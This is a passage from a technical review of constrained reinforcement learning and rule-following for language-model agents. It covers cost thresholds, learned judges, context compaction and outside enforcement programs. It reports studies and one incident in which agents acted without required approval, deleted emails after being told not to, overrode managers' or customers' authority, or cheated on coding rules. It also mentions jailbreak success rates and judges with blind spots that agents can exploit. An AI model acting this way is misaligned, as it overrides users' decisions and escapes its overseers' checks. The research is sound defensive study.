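| Lava | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Floor | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Grass or exit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 0.0 |

The lava adds 0.4 to the cost in both runs, and the exit subtracts 0.4 in the run where the agent obeys the rule. Each run's total cost stays the same, so each policy's expected cost does too. Gelo and colleagues prove that the same policies therefore meet the threshold and the same policy is best, however poor the predictions are.

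This proof adds up costs without a discount, although the paper's definition of the constrained problem includes one. With γ = 0.9, the total for the obedient run in the table would be about 0.10 instead of 0, because the refund comes after the costs and is discounted more.

TTCT fails this test even without a discount. It adds its extra costs to the 1 for a violation, and it never subtracts them if an agent touches lava and then avoids grass. Spreading the cost in TTCT therefore gives feedback sooner but also makes the constraint stricter. The stricter constraint could explain part of the fall from 0.56 to 0.28.

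Another comparison by Dong and colleagues provides some evidence against this. They plotted the reward and violation probability of 200 policies trained with each kind of cost, and picked out those that no other policy beat on both measures. The best policies trained with predicted costs offered better combinations of reward and safety than the best trained with the other kind. A stricter limit alone would normally improve safety at the expense of reward, although the early end of a run makes this less clear.

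Gelo and colleagues' results show that denser costs can help without any text. In simulated traffic and with a robot arm, their agents committed fewer violations than agents that learned from the final cost alone. They report a roughly fivefold reduction with no statistically significant loss of reward. The result held up reasonably well when they moved the supervisor's stop by up to 15 steps or reversed a fifth of the labels. But these agents learned from recordings, so the size of the effect does not carry over to TTCT.

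Redistribution can also penalise a step that did no harm. Gelo and colleagues point out that the LSTM learns which events tend to precede violations, not which events cause them. If the runs that ended on grass usually went through a particular door, the LSTM would assign a cost to passing through it, even if the agent could take that route safely. The correction at the end keeps the total right but doesn't remove the misleading signal at the door.

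Frequent feedback doesn't help if it carries the wrong information. The image scores that Tetteh and Fleming tested were available at almost every step, but none rose before a collision.

### Learning the rule from labels

If a designer can write the rule in temporal logic, an automaton can detect violations without learning from examples. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) convert the violations that automata detect into costs and train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier. They report consistently fewer violations in a navigation task and a driving simulator.

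Low and Kumar consider the opposite case, in which nobody can write the rule down but someone can recognise a run that breaks it. Their safety model receives trajectories labelled safe or unsafe, and no text. A recurrent network, similar to an LSTM, keeps a summary h of the run so far. At each step, the model uses the state, the action and this summary to estimate the probability that the step is safe. The probability that the whole run is safe is the product

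$$P(\text{safe})=\prod_{t=0}^{T}P_t(\text{safe}\mid s_t,h_t,a_t).$$

If three steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2, the run has a probability of about 0.20, so one clearly unsafe step is enough to make the whole run count as unsafe. Small doubts also add up over a long run. With a probability of 0.999 at each of 200 steps, the product is only 0.82.

The designer asks for at least 90 per cent of runs to be safe. This is a requirement on an average of products, while the standard methods need an average of sums. Low and Kumar therefore take logarithms and require

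$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}-\log P_t\Big]\le-\log 0.9\approx0.105 .$$

Each step now has a cost of −log P_t, which is 0 if the step is certainly safe. The sum of these costs must stay below a threshold of 0.105 on average. A rule that nobody has written down thus becomes an ordinary cost constraint, with h as the memory state.

The new constraint implies the original one but can be much stricter. Suppose the model gives safe runs a probability of 1 and unsafe runs a probability of 0.01. Each unsafe run then has a cost of 4.6, so only about 2.3 per cent of runs may be unsafe, instead of the original 10 per cent. If the model gives unsafe runs a probability of 0.001, the limit falls to 1.5 per cent. The permitted share of violations therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as the designer's target.

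In practice, the strictness seems to have helped. Low and Kumar also tried adjusting the Lagrange multiplier with the original average of products, and the resulting agents missed the 90 per cent target in all the main robot tasks. They conclude that this version set the multiplier too low.

The safety model learned from about 400,000 trajectories per task, which came from an agent learning without a constraint and were labelled by a script. In one task, a ball or car moving in circles breaks the rule if it spends more than 15 per cent of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone, which means four or more steps. The safety model never received this definition, but it classified 97 to 99 per cent of trajectories correctly across the tasks.

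The policy without the summary h did worse in three of the tasks, but in that version the critics that forecast reward and safety also lacked h. A critic without h has to learn one forecast for all the histories that lead to the same state, so the comparison measures the value of memory in the whole system rather than in the policy alone.

A model trained on labels doesn't have to interpret language, but it learns only the rule behind those labels. To replace "no grass after lava" with "no water after lava", someone would have to label new trajectories or relabel the old ones. With TTCT, the user can change the sentence instead, if the model can interpret the new one.

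### When the cost and the limit are both unknown

A script can label hundreds of thousands of trajectories, which is too many for a person. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, reduce the work by asking an evaluator only about trajectories that contain enough new states. The evaluator labels a stretch of a trajectory as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and every state-action pair in the stretch gets that label. A pair has a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

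With enough labels, this method doesn't miss actions that are always unsafe, but it may mark harmless ones as unsafe. If the entrance to a building appears in six unsafe stretches and four safe ones, the method treats entering the building as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that such errors can only overestimate the cost, so a policy that complies with the learned cost also complies with the true one. But the learned cost depends only on the present state and action, so it can't represent a rule that permits grass before lava and forbids it afterwards.

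In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) keep the history and don't require a known limit. They assume that an evaluator accepts a run as long as a hidden total stays within a hidden limit, and that a rejected run can't become acceptable again. Their estimator gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to step t is the estimated probability that the agent has not yet broken the rule. As in Low and Kumar's work, each step's cost is the negative logarithm of its factor.

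In the experiments, a hidden limit of 25 on total cost decided whether a run was acceptable. The designer separately chose how often runs should be acceptable, again 90 per cent. An evaluator's labels show where the cost limit lies, but not how many unacceptable runs would be tolerable.

The estimator needs very little memory for this kind of rule. Its recurrent network has two layers with four numbers each, and the policy receives the resulting summary. During training, the system selects for labeling the runs whose estimated cost is most uncertain.

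The table shows four of the tasks. The agents in the middle column knew the true cost and the limit of 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost: cost, reward | TraCeS: cost, reward | Runs labelled for TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot in a circle | 21.5, 46.6 | 16.2, 43.2 | 5,830 |
| Four-legged robot | 14.4, 3,313 | 19.5, 2,885 | 4,657 |
| One-legged hopper | 29.1, 1,046 | 17.1, 1,611 | 2,993 |
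| Two-legged walker | 10.3, 2,682 | 24.1, 2,211 | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept the average cost at or below 25 in all eight tasks of the main comparison. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded that limit in three of them, even though it had access to the true cost. TraCeS usually earned less reward, though the hopper was a clear exception. The evaluator did more work than the number of labelled runs suggests, because in these tasks it gave a verdict after every 20 steps, or up to 50 verdicts in a run of 1,000 steps. The estimator had also learned from existing recordings beforehand.

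TraCeS also compared well with Chirra and colleagues' method, which was given the limit. That method was often overcautious, with average costs below 6 in five of the eight tasks, which fits the proof that it can only overestimate the cost. But the comparison may put it at a disadvantage, because Chirra and colleagues designed it for labels that mark whether a stretch contains anything unsafe, whereas Low and colleagues labelled the stretches for both methods by whether the running total had exceeded 25.

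In a small test, a person judged whether a running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs per training attempt, TraCeS avoided falls more often than the two other methods tested. Falls are easy to recognise, so the test doesn't show how consistently people would apply a rule with a less obvious boundary. *SafeMIL* (2025) needs even less labelling because it learns from a limited number of violating trajectories and many unlabelled ones.

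TraCeS concentrates its costs near the moment when the running total passes 25. This makes violations easy to locate but gives less warning than TTCT's costs do. Under "After you touch lava, don't step on grass", an agent that has touched only lava has not yet broken the rule, so a perfect TraCeS estimator would leave the probability at 1 after the lava and assign the entire cost to the grass. The estimator's memory would distinguish forbidden grass from permitted grass, but the cost critic would still have to learn that touching lava makes a later violation possible.

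## Rules for agents built on language models

The policies described so far were mostly small networks that moved through grids or steered robots, and language models only helped to judge their behaviour. A language model can also be the agent. It reads a conversation, writes replies and makes *tool calls*, which are structured commands that other software carries out, such as sending an email or changing a flight. The constrained problem is the same except that its terms refer to text.

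*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats text generation as a series of decisions, each of which adds one *token* (a word or word fragment). The state x is all the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state is x with a added at the end. The policy is the model itself, which gives every possible next token a probability. Each kind of harm has its own cost function and cost threshold.

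A designer can also treat a whole reply or a tool call as one action, and this choice changes what a discounted threshold permits. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent writes 1,000 tokens before its third tool call, which sends a forbidden email. If every token is a step, the violation counts for about 0.00004, so a threshold of 0.0001 would let the agent send the email every time. If every tool call is a step, the violation counts for 0.98. Tool calls are the more natural unit for rules about what an agent does, and a run usually has so few that the designer can drop the discount.

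Because the state contains the whole conversation, a cost based on state and action can express a rule about the order of events, such as a rule that the user must approve an email before the agent sends it. The user's approval changes the state, whereas the two agents at the edge of the pool were in the same state. The transcript serves as the memory, but the agent must still work out from it whether the rule's condition holds, and can do so only while the relevant text is there.

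### Approval before sending

The rule "Do not send the message before I have approved it" requires an automaton with two memory states, *waiting* and *approved*. The automaton starts in *waiting* and moves to *approved* when the user approves the draft. Calling the sending tool has a cost of 1 in *waiting* and 0 in *approved*.

| Event | State before | Cost | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shows a draft | waiting | 0 | waiting |
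| User writes "fine, send it" | waiting | 0 | approved |
| Agent changes the date in the draft | approved | 0 | waiting |
| Agent sends the message | waiting | 1 | waiting |

The third row is there because the designer decided that approval covers only the version the user saw. Without that row, the last step would have zero cost. A permitted send should also return the automaton to waiting, or one approval would cover every later message.

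A program can recognise a call to the sending tool with certainty, but not a user's approval, which comes in ordinary language. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) builds a similar automaton for an airline's customer-service agent. The agent must describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the automaton to *confirmed*, and any other customer message moves it back to *chatting*. The agent can look things up in both states but can change bookings only in *confirmed*. Sikaroudi points out that the test is crude, because it accepts "yes, but not that one". The automaton also allows several changes after a single yes.

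### Learning costs from examples

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose training a language model under several cost limits at once. The designer sets these limits as a vector H, with one entry for each kind of harm, such as toxic language. The method learns the costs from examples of good and bad behaviour. The paper also mentions a mapping from a written rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", to a cost function, but the method doesn't use one.

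Their experiment tests only part of this proposal. The agent crosses a grid of 5 by 5 rooms and receives its position as a sentence, such as "You are in room (2, 3)". One room is dangerous from the start, and a second becomes dangerous during training. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and loses 0.5 times the predicted cost at each step. The 0.5 is fixed, so training does not use H. The agent also could not follow a rule about order, because the sentence gives only its present room.

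The table shows averages over ten trials. The simple agent stores a value for each room and move. DistilBERT is a small, old language model.

| Agent and cost | Safe arrivals, one danger | Violations per run, one danger | Violations per run, two dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, learned cost | 21% | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| Simple, hand-written cost | 21% | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| Simple, no cost | 16% | 1.76 | 2.59 |
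| DistilBERT, learned cost | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| DistilBERT, hand-written cost | 90% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, no cost | 30% | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Chua and colleagues emphasise that DistilBERT committed no violations with the learned cost, but it also rarely reached the goal, and an agent can avoid violations by staying near the start. The same model did far better with the hand-written cost. The learned cost may have been too broad, because every step of a bad example is labelled "unsafe", including the harmless steps on the way to the dangerous room.

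Chen and colleagues do learn thresholds, but of another kind. Their system, SaP, takes the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text and converts them into a list of features f. The text counts as safe if

$$\phi_k\cdot f\le\tilde\xi_k\quad\text{for every } k.$$

SaP learns the weights φ and the limits ξ̃ from texts that people or tests have labelled safe or unsafe. Each limit is a detection cutoff for a single text, not a cap on how often the model may produce unsafe ones. If a text crosses a limit while the model is writing it, SaP shifts the model's internal numbers towards a nearby point that passes, and the model picks its next token from there.

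SaP was trained on examples of the three most effective of nine ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers, then tested against all nine. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent for Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent for Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 per cent for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, Ministral often produced incoherent text under attack, so some of the failed attacks may have resulted in nonsense rather than a refusal.

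All three models are small and outdated, and none of the tests involved a rule about the order of actions. SaP could in principle learn to distinguish an approved email from an unapproved one if it had labelled examples of both, because the internal numbers depend on all the text so far.

### Robots with a collision budget

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a language model that also processes images. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, define it as a rule that chooses movements from a written instruction and everything the robot has observed so far. *SafeVLA* (2025) trains such policies as a CMDP, with a cost for unsafe behaviour. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same in a learned video simulator, which predicts what the camera would show after each movement, so the policy can be trained without trial and error on a real robot.

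For each imagined run, one network estimates progress on the task and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of the run is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier with a cost threshold of 0.2.

The robot could hit something in every run and stay within this budget, because a run with three certain collision steps and no risk at any other step has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19. The chosen policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the robot meets the original constraint when deployed.

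They compared the policies on simulated tasks with a robot arm. They trained every policy with obstacles near the target object, and in the second test they moved the obstacles into the arm's path. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the percentage completed without a collision in brackets.

| Method | Obstacles near the target | Obstacles in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Copying safe demonstrations | 52.1 (39.0) | 52.1 (43.4) |
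| SafeVLA | 54.3 (45.0) | 56.5 (49.5) |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 (53.3) | 57.0 (49.6) |

Both constrained methods made the robot safer than copying demonstrations did, but SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA nearly disappeared when the obstacles moved. In the first test, about one in six of the tasks SafeDojo completed still involved a collision. In a few trials on a real robot, it completed 76 per cent of tasks, and 70 per cent without a collision.

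In *SafeDojo*, the written instruction tells the robot what to do, while the cost always concerns collisions. If a user added "don't pick up the knife before I have moved my hand" to the instruction, the cost would not change.

### Order rules in the prompt

Most developers write each rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, rather than training the model under a cost threshold for each rule. This can work very well in calm conditions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on banking rules, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing information and screening a transfer before making it. In three of the software set-ups, the agents broke no rule about the order of steps in 144 relevant episodes, and in a fourth they broke such rules five times. Even with no violations in 144 independent episodes, the true violation probability could still be about 2 per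 cent.

Sikaroudi found the same with cooperative customers. An agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 that had the rule only in its prompt got a clear yes before every change in 50 airline tasks. Sikaroudi then had another language model play customers who answered the first request for confirmation with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking". The agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 of these runs, and one based on the older GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

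The benchmark's own score missed most of these violations. In the first set of runs with impatient customers, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the final booking was as expected. A limit on the average could also hide the problem, as it did when few runs touched grass. If one customer in ten is impatient and the agent breaks the rule with 23 per cent of them, the overall violation probability is only 2.3 per cent.

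Agents break more rules in longer tasks, though forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arrange medical care for simulated patients. Some sent out appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them, or scheduled care without the patient's permission. Among runs that achieved everything the task required, those with a violation took 80 steps, compared with 56 for those without. But the first violation typically came 42 per cent of the way through, and in about a third of the runs it came in the first third. Agents had read the guide to authority and consent in 76 per cent of runs.

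*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) puts more pressure on the agent by setting tasks that it can complete only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's sign-off or a customer's consent, and by prompting it again whenever it stops early. Twelve open models broke the rules protecting that authority, usually after reading them and writing them down. They broke a rule more often when it appeared in a company document than when the user stated it.

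An agent can also have the whole history in its prompt and still misjudge the current state. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked small models to archive log files without touching any that were locked. The prompt always contained the full record of events, including occasional messages that a certain file's lock had switched, but these messages didn't give the new setting. A file that starts unlocked and switches twice is unlocked again, so the agent has to track every switch, as a two-state automaton would.

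When Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it could reason in writing first, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3 per cent. In episodes of 16 turns instead of 8, the rates were 28.5 per cent without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.8 per cent with it.

Notes from earlier turns helped while they were correct, but they could become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 moments when the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 31 cases if it could see its old notes and in 10 if it couldn't. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they also have to compute the memory state from the transcript.

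### When the transcript gets shorter

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the transcript, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent no longer has it.

In early 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway and continued after Yue told it several times to stop. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes Yue as saying that it could not be stopped by phone and that Yue had to run to the computer. In a post that the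 programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that the method had worked on a small test inbox, and attributed the failure to the size of the real inbox, which triggered compaction and lost the instruction.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent never deleted an email. Afterwards, a message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of these, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, possibly because some summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

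Other experiments show that the problem isn't specific to one model or one inbox. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to break those rules. The models never did so while the rule was still in their context, but after compaction they did in 30 per cent of episodes. In a smaller test, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the *system message*, a separate block of instructions that the software doesn't summarise.

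Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied more capable coding agents in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). One task was to recreate a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no building on the original program. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, despite explicit instructions from the software to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. These omissions didn't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

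In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6.2 per cent of requests for features. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task. An agent can also rediscover a requested feature from its half-finished files, but those files don't record prohibitions.

Prohibitions may weaken even when the transcript is complete. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared prohibitions with instructions to do something, in conversations of up to 25 turns. Agents complied less and less with the prohibitions but kept following the other instructions.

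One remedy is to store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a program extract them from the transcript and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90 per cent of them, compared with an average of 17 per cent for ordinary compaction. But to follow a rule about the order of events, an agent also needs a record of what has happened. If the summary keeps "don't send before I approve" but omits the approval, the agent will probably ask again. Omitting an unsubscription is worse when the rule is "don't email customers after they unsubscribe", because the agent no longer knows that the rule applies to that customer.

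### Checking the rule outside the model

A program outside the model can keep both the rule and the record of events. In Sikaroudi's system, the automaton determines which tools the agent gets. Until the user says "yes", the program leaves the tools for changing bookings off the agent's list and rejects any call to them. With this gate, the agent made no unconfirmed changes, but Sikaroudi notes that this result was guaranteed because the gate and the measurement use the same test for a "yes".

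The gate had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. With impatient customers, the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent completed 105 of 128 tasks with the gate and 112 without it, and the GPT-4.1 agent completed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. In most of the tasks that only the ungated Haiku agent completed, the gated agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. Before the GPT-4.1 runs, Sikaroudi therefore added instructions to explain that a clear yes was necessary and to ask again.

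As with the grass rule, the agent needs the automaton's state as input. In an early run, the model treated a result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then added a list of the currently available actions to every tool result.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) handle more detailed rules with Agent-C, a program that records every tool call and its result. For example, an agent may open an order in a shop's system only if it has already looked up the customer's identity and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks the second condition against the shop's own data, which the transcript may not contain. If a proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another call.

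With the rules only in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 77.4 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7 per cent. With Agent-C, both complied in every case. They also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, with Claude rising from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent and GPT-5 from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. As with temporal logic, Agent-C's guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in translating a rule from English.

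### What each approach has to remember

To follow a rule about order, an agent needs the rule and the relevant events. The three approaches store them in different places:

| Approach | Where the rule is | Where the events are | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with an average cost | the model's parameters | the transcript | average cost over the training runs |
| Rule in the prompt | the transcript or system message | the transcript | nothing explicit |
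| Outside program | the program | the program's own record | every call that it checks |

A model that has learned always to ask before sending would keep that habit after compaction. It would still need the transcript to tell whether the user had approved the current draft, so its training should include shortened transcripts as well as complete ones. Training would also be a difficult way to add a rule that a user makes up for a single afternoon. A prompt can include such a rule immediately, but it sets no limit on how often the agent may break it.

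An outside program gives the strongest guarantee, but only for actions it can recognise. For example, it can block a call to the sending tool until the user approves. The rule "Don't mention the diagnosis before the doctor has spoken to the patient" is harder to enforce, because the agent can break it in any sentence of a reply, without calling a tool. The program would need a model to decide whether a sentence reveals the diagnosis, and that model could miss violations or raise false alarms.

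## Choosing the threshold from the words

Crowd workers wrote the rule "You can get in lava, but only once" for HazardWorld. A designer can use its limit directly as the threshold in the constrained problem. The workers also wrote "Waters are dangerous, so do not cross them," which contains no number, but the constrained problem still requires a threshold.

Even the sentence with a number leaves something out. If N is the number of steps on lava in a run, the speaker's wish has the form

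$$P(N>k)\le\varepsilon .$$

The *stated count* k is the number of times the agent may do something. The *tolerated risk* ε is the highest probability of exceeding k that the speaker would accept. "Only once" means k = 1, and "up to 5 times" means k = 5. "Never" and "avoid" suggest k = 0. "Be careful" may not specify k, and none of these phrases specifies ε.

The usual constraint, E[N] ≤ h, has a single threshold, h, which papers use for either a count or a risk. A designer who sets h to the stated count, k, also sets the tolerated risk without meaning to. An agent that averages k steps can exceed the count in up to k/(k + 1) of its runs, which is half of them for "only once", 83 per cent for "up to 5 times" and none for a ban. The tolerated risk therefore rises with the count, although a speaker who raises the count from one to five hasn't said that exceeding it matters less.

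Yang and colleagues trained POLCO's predictor to recover the number in each worker's prompt, so it learns only the stated count. They didn't ask the workers what chance of exceeding that count they would accept.

PPO-CP and SMALL leave the threshold to the designer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, each task has 20 instructions, but the formula has only one budget. Wang and colleagues call SMALL's limit a "user-defined budget", but the user's sentence doesn't affect it. They compare SMALL's costs with those of other methods, which doesn't show whether the agents stayed within a budget.

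### The unit of cost

A threshold has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of harm. If a designer multiplies every cost by a factor m, the expected cost also grows by m, so

$$J_{mC}(\pi)=m\,J_C(\pi)\le mh\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J_C(\pi)\le h .$$

A limit of 0.1 with a cost of 1 per violation allows the same policies as a limit of 10 with a cost of 100 per violation.

Multiplying both the cost and the threshold by m can still affect training, even though the set of permitted policies stays the same. In the Lagrangian update, the gap between cost and threshold becomes m times larger, so the multiplier changes m times faster. The penalty is this multiplier times the cost, which is also m times larger. With m = 10, the penalty for a violation therefore adapts a hundred times faster, which may make training unstable.

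The relative costs of different violations are a separate choice from the threshold. On SMALL's simulated motorway, a crash has five times the cost of a broken traffic rule, so a budget of 5 allows one crash or five broken rules. Someone who says "keep left and don't crash" has not agreed that these are equivalent.

The threshold is easier to judge in a familiar unit, such as a probability, a number of steps on lava, or money. For a robot that might break a £40 vase, a limit of £0.04 per run allows a breakage in one run out of 1,000, and the vase's owner can say whether that is acceptable.

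### Taking "never" as zero

A threshold of zero has advantages as a reading of "never". It needs no unit, because any multiple of zero is zero, and it means the same for one run as for a million. Xue and colleagues use it in their formal problem.

However, a threshold of zero may be impossible for any policy to meet, as when a robot is already sliding towards a pool too fast to stop, or when outcomes are random. The robot with a 1 in 2,000 chance of slipping onto the lava at each step slips at least once in 9.5 per cent of 200-step runs, however carefully it chooses its moves.

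Suppose this robot can avoid the risk only by staying on its charging station, and the reward for cleaning is 1. With a threshold of 0 and an adjustment size η of 0.5, a Lagrangian method adds about 0.048 to the multiplier after every round in which the robot works. After about 220 rounds, the multiplier passes 10.5 and the expected penalty outweighs the reward. The best policy is then to stay on the charging station, which satisfies "never step on the lava" but leaves the floor dirty.

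A speaker who wants a clean floor probably means something closer to "as rarely as the job allows". A designer can express this by fixing the reward that the agent must earn and minimising the probability of a violation. In the pool example with grass in half of all runs, an agent with memory that must earn 0.80 never has to break the rule, while one that must earn 0.84 has to break it in a tenth of its runs. The speaker then chooses a required amount of work instead of an acceptable risk, which may be easier.

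"Never" could also refer to the robot's choices rather than to what happens. The designer would then count deliberate steps onto lava and ignore slips. A threshold of zero is then attainable as long as the robot always has another move, but it gives the robot no reason to stay away from the edge, where a slip is most likely to end in the lava.

### Judges that make mistakes

When a learned model assigns the costs, a zero threshold can fail even without accidents. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted steps. Over 200 steps, a policy that never breaks the rule has a predicted cost of 200 × 0.01 = 2, so any threshold below 2 excludes it.

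Raising the threshold makes room for the false alarms but also for real violations. Let T be the number of steps in a run, v the average number that break the rule, f the false-alarm rate and r the recall, the share of violations that the model detects. The constraint on the predicted cost is

$$rv+f(T-v)\le h\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad v\le\frac{h-fT}{r-f}.$$

PPO-CP's judge reached a recall of 98 per cent after fine-tuning. With that recall and a threshold of 3, v can be as high as (3 − 2)/(0.98 − 0.01), or 1.03, so the threshold allows about one real violation per run.

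The designer could set the threshold to exactly 2, but this works only if the false-alarm rate really is 1 per cent. If it is 0.5 per cent, a faultless policy has a predicted cost of only 1, and the unused part of the threshold again allows about one violation per run. To keep this allowance below one violation in 100 runs, the designer must know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.005 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely would take roughly 16 million permitted steps with reliable labels.

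The usual accuracy figures don't give the false-alarm rate directly. PPO-CP's judge had a precision of 89.8 per cent, so about nine in ten of its alarms were real. If one in ten of the tested steps was a violation, these figures imply false alarms on about 1.2 per cent of permitted steps. If the same judge monitored a safer policy that broke the rule once in 200 steps, it would raise about 2.5 false alarms for each real one, and its precision would fall to 28 per cent. False alarms therefore make up a larger share of the predicted cost as the agent breaks the rule less often.

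False alarms also tend to cluster in certain scenes, and a policy can lower its predicted cost by avoiding those scenes, as some of PPO-CP's agents may have done. Missed violations can cluster too. If the judge misses violations at random, a threshold of zero still forbids all of them, because each has some chance of being detected. But if the judge never detects water in the shade, the agent can walk through shaded pools in every run with a predicted cost of zero.

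### Ten runs or a million

A statement of tolerated risk must also include the period or number of runs it covers. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, ten runs have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one, and a million runs have 10,000 violations on average.

The owner of a household robot and its manufacturer can therefore judge the same threshold very differently. At one cleaning a day, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per cleaning means a broken vase about every 27 years, which many owners would accept. A manufacturer with a million such robots would expect 100 broken vases a day. To expect no more than one a day, it would need a limit of 1 in a million per cleaning.

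Violations may also be unevenly distributed among owners. If a policy breaks something every day in homes with a glass table near the door but never in other homes, and 1 per cent of homes have such a table, its average daily violation probability is 1 per cent. An owner who asked for breakages to be "rare" presumably meant rare in their own home.

### How people turn words into numbers

Since the 1960s, psychologists have collected the numbers people attach to words such as "rare". A designer could perhaps use these numbers to set the threshold, but they vary greatly.

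Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how members of the public interpret these words in medicine. They pooled the average answers and also recorded the lowest and highest numbers that individuals gave:

| Word | Average | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0–80% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 0–90% |
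| Unlikely | 18% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 10–100% |

The European Commission's guidelines for medicine labels define "rare" as a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. The average reader takes the word to mean a probability at least a hundred times higher. For a robot that cleans once a day, "spills should be rare" would permit about one spill every three years at the top of the official range, and 36 a year under the average reader's interpretation.

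Official definitions don't remove the confusion. In two large studies with 1,053 participants, about 70 per cent of people gave a number outside the official range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a similar pattern for the official scale used in climate reports, with people overestimating low probabilities and underestimating high ones.

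Stronger expressions lower the typical number, though not to zero. In a survey described on the University of Illinois page *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 5 per cent for "almost no chance" and from 5 to 10 per cent for "highly unlikely". *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists medians of 2 and 5 per cent for these expressions, with a spread of about 17 percentage points for each. A spread that wide around such a narrow middle suggests that a few people gave very high numbers, and some of them may have misread the words. Kucharski removed extreme answers for this reason from *CAPphrase*, a dataset from a 2026 online quiz with over 5,000 participants, giving the example of someone who reads "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

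Even "impossible" does not always mean a probability of zero. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) cites an earlier study in which people put it at around 3 per cent. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several older studies into a table of 115 expressions, which gives "impossible" a value of 0. A designer told to make an accident "impossible" could therefore find support for allowing no accidents or for allowing about one in 33 runs.

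People also round their answers. In the quiz results presented in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than half of the numbers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. One participant in five rounded every answer. Someone who rounds to multiples of 10 can't express a limit between 0 and 10 per cent, where most thresholds for serious harm would have to be.

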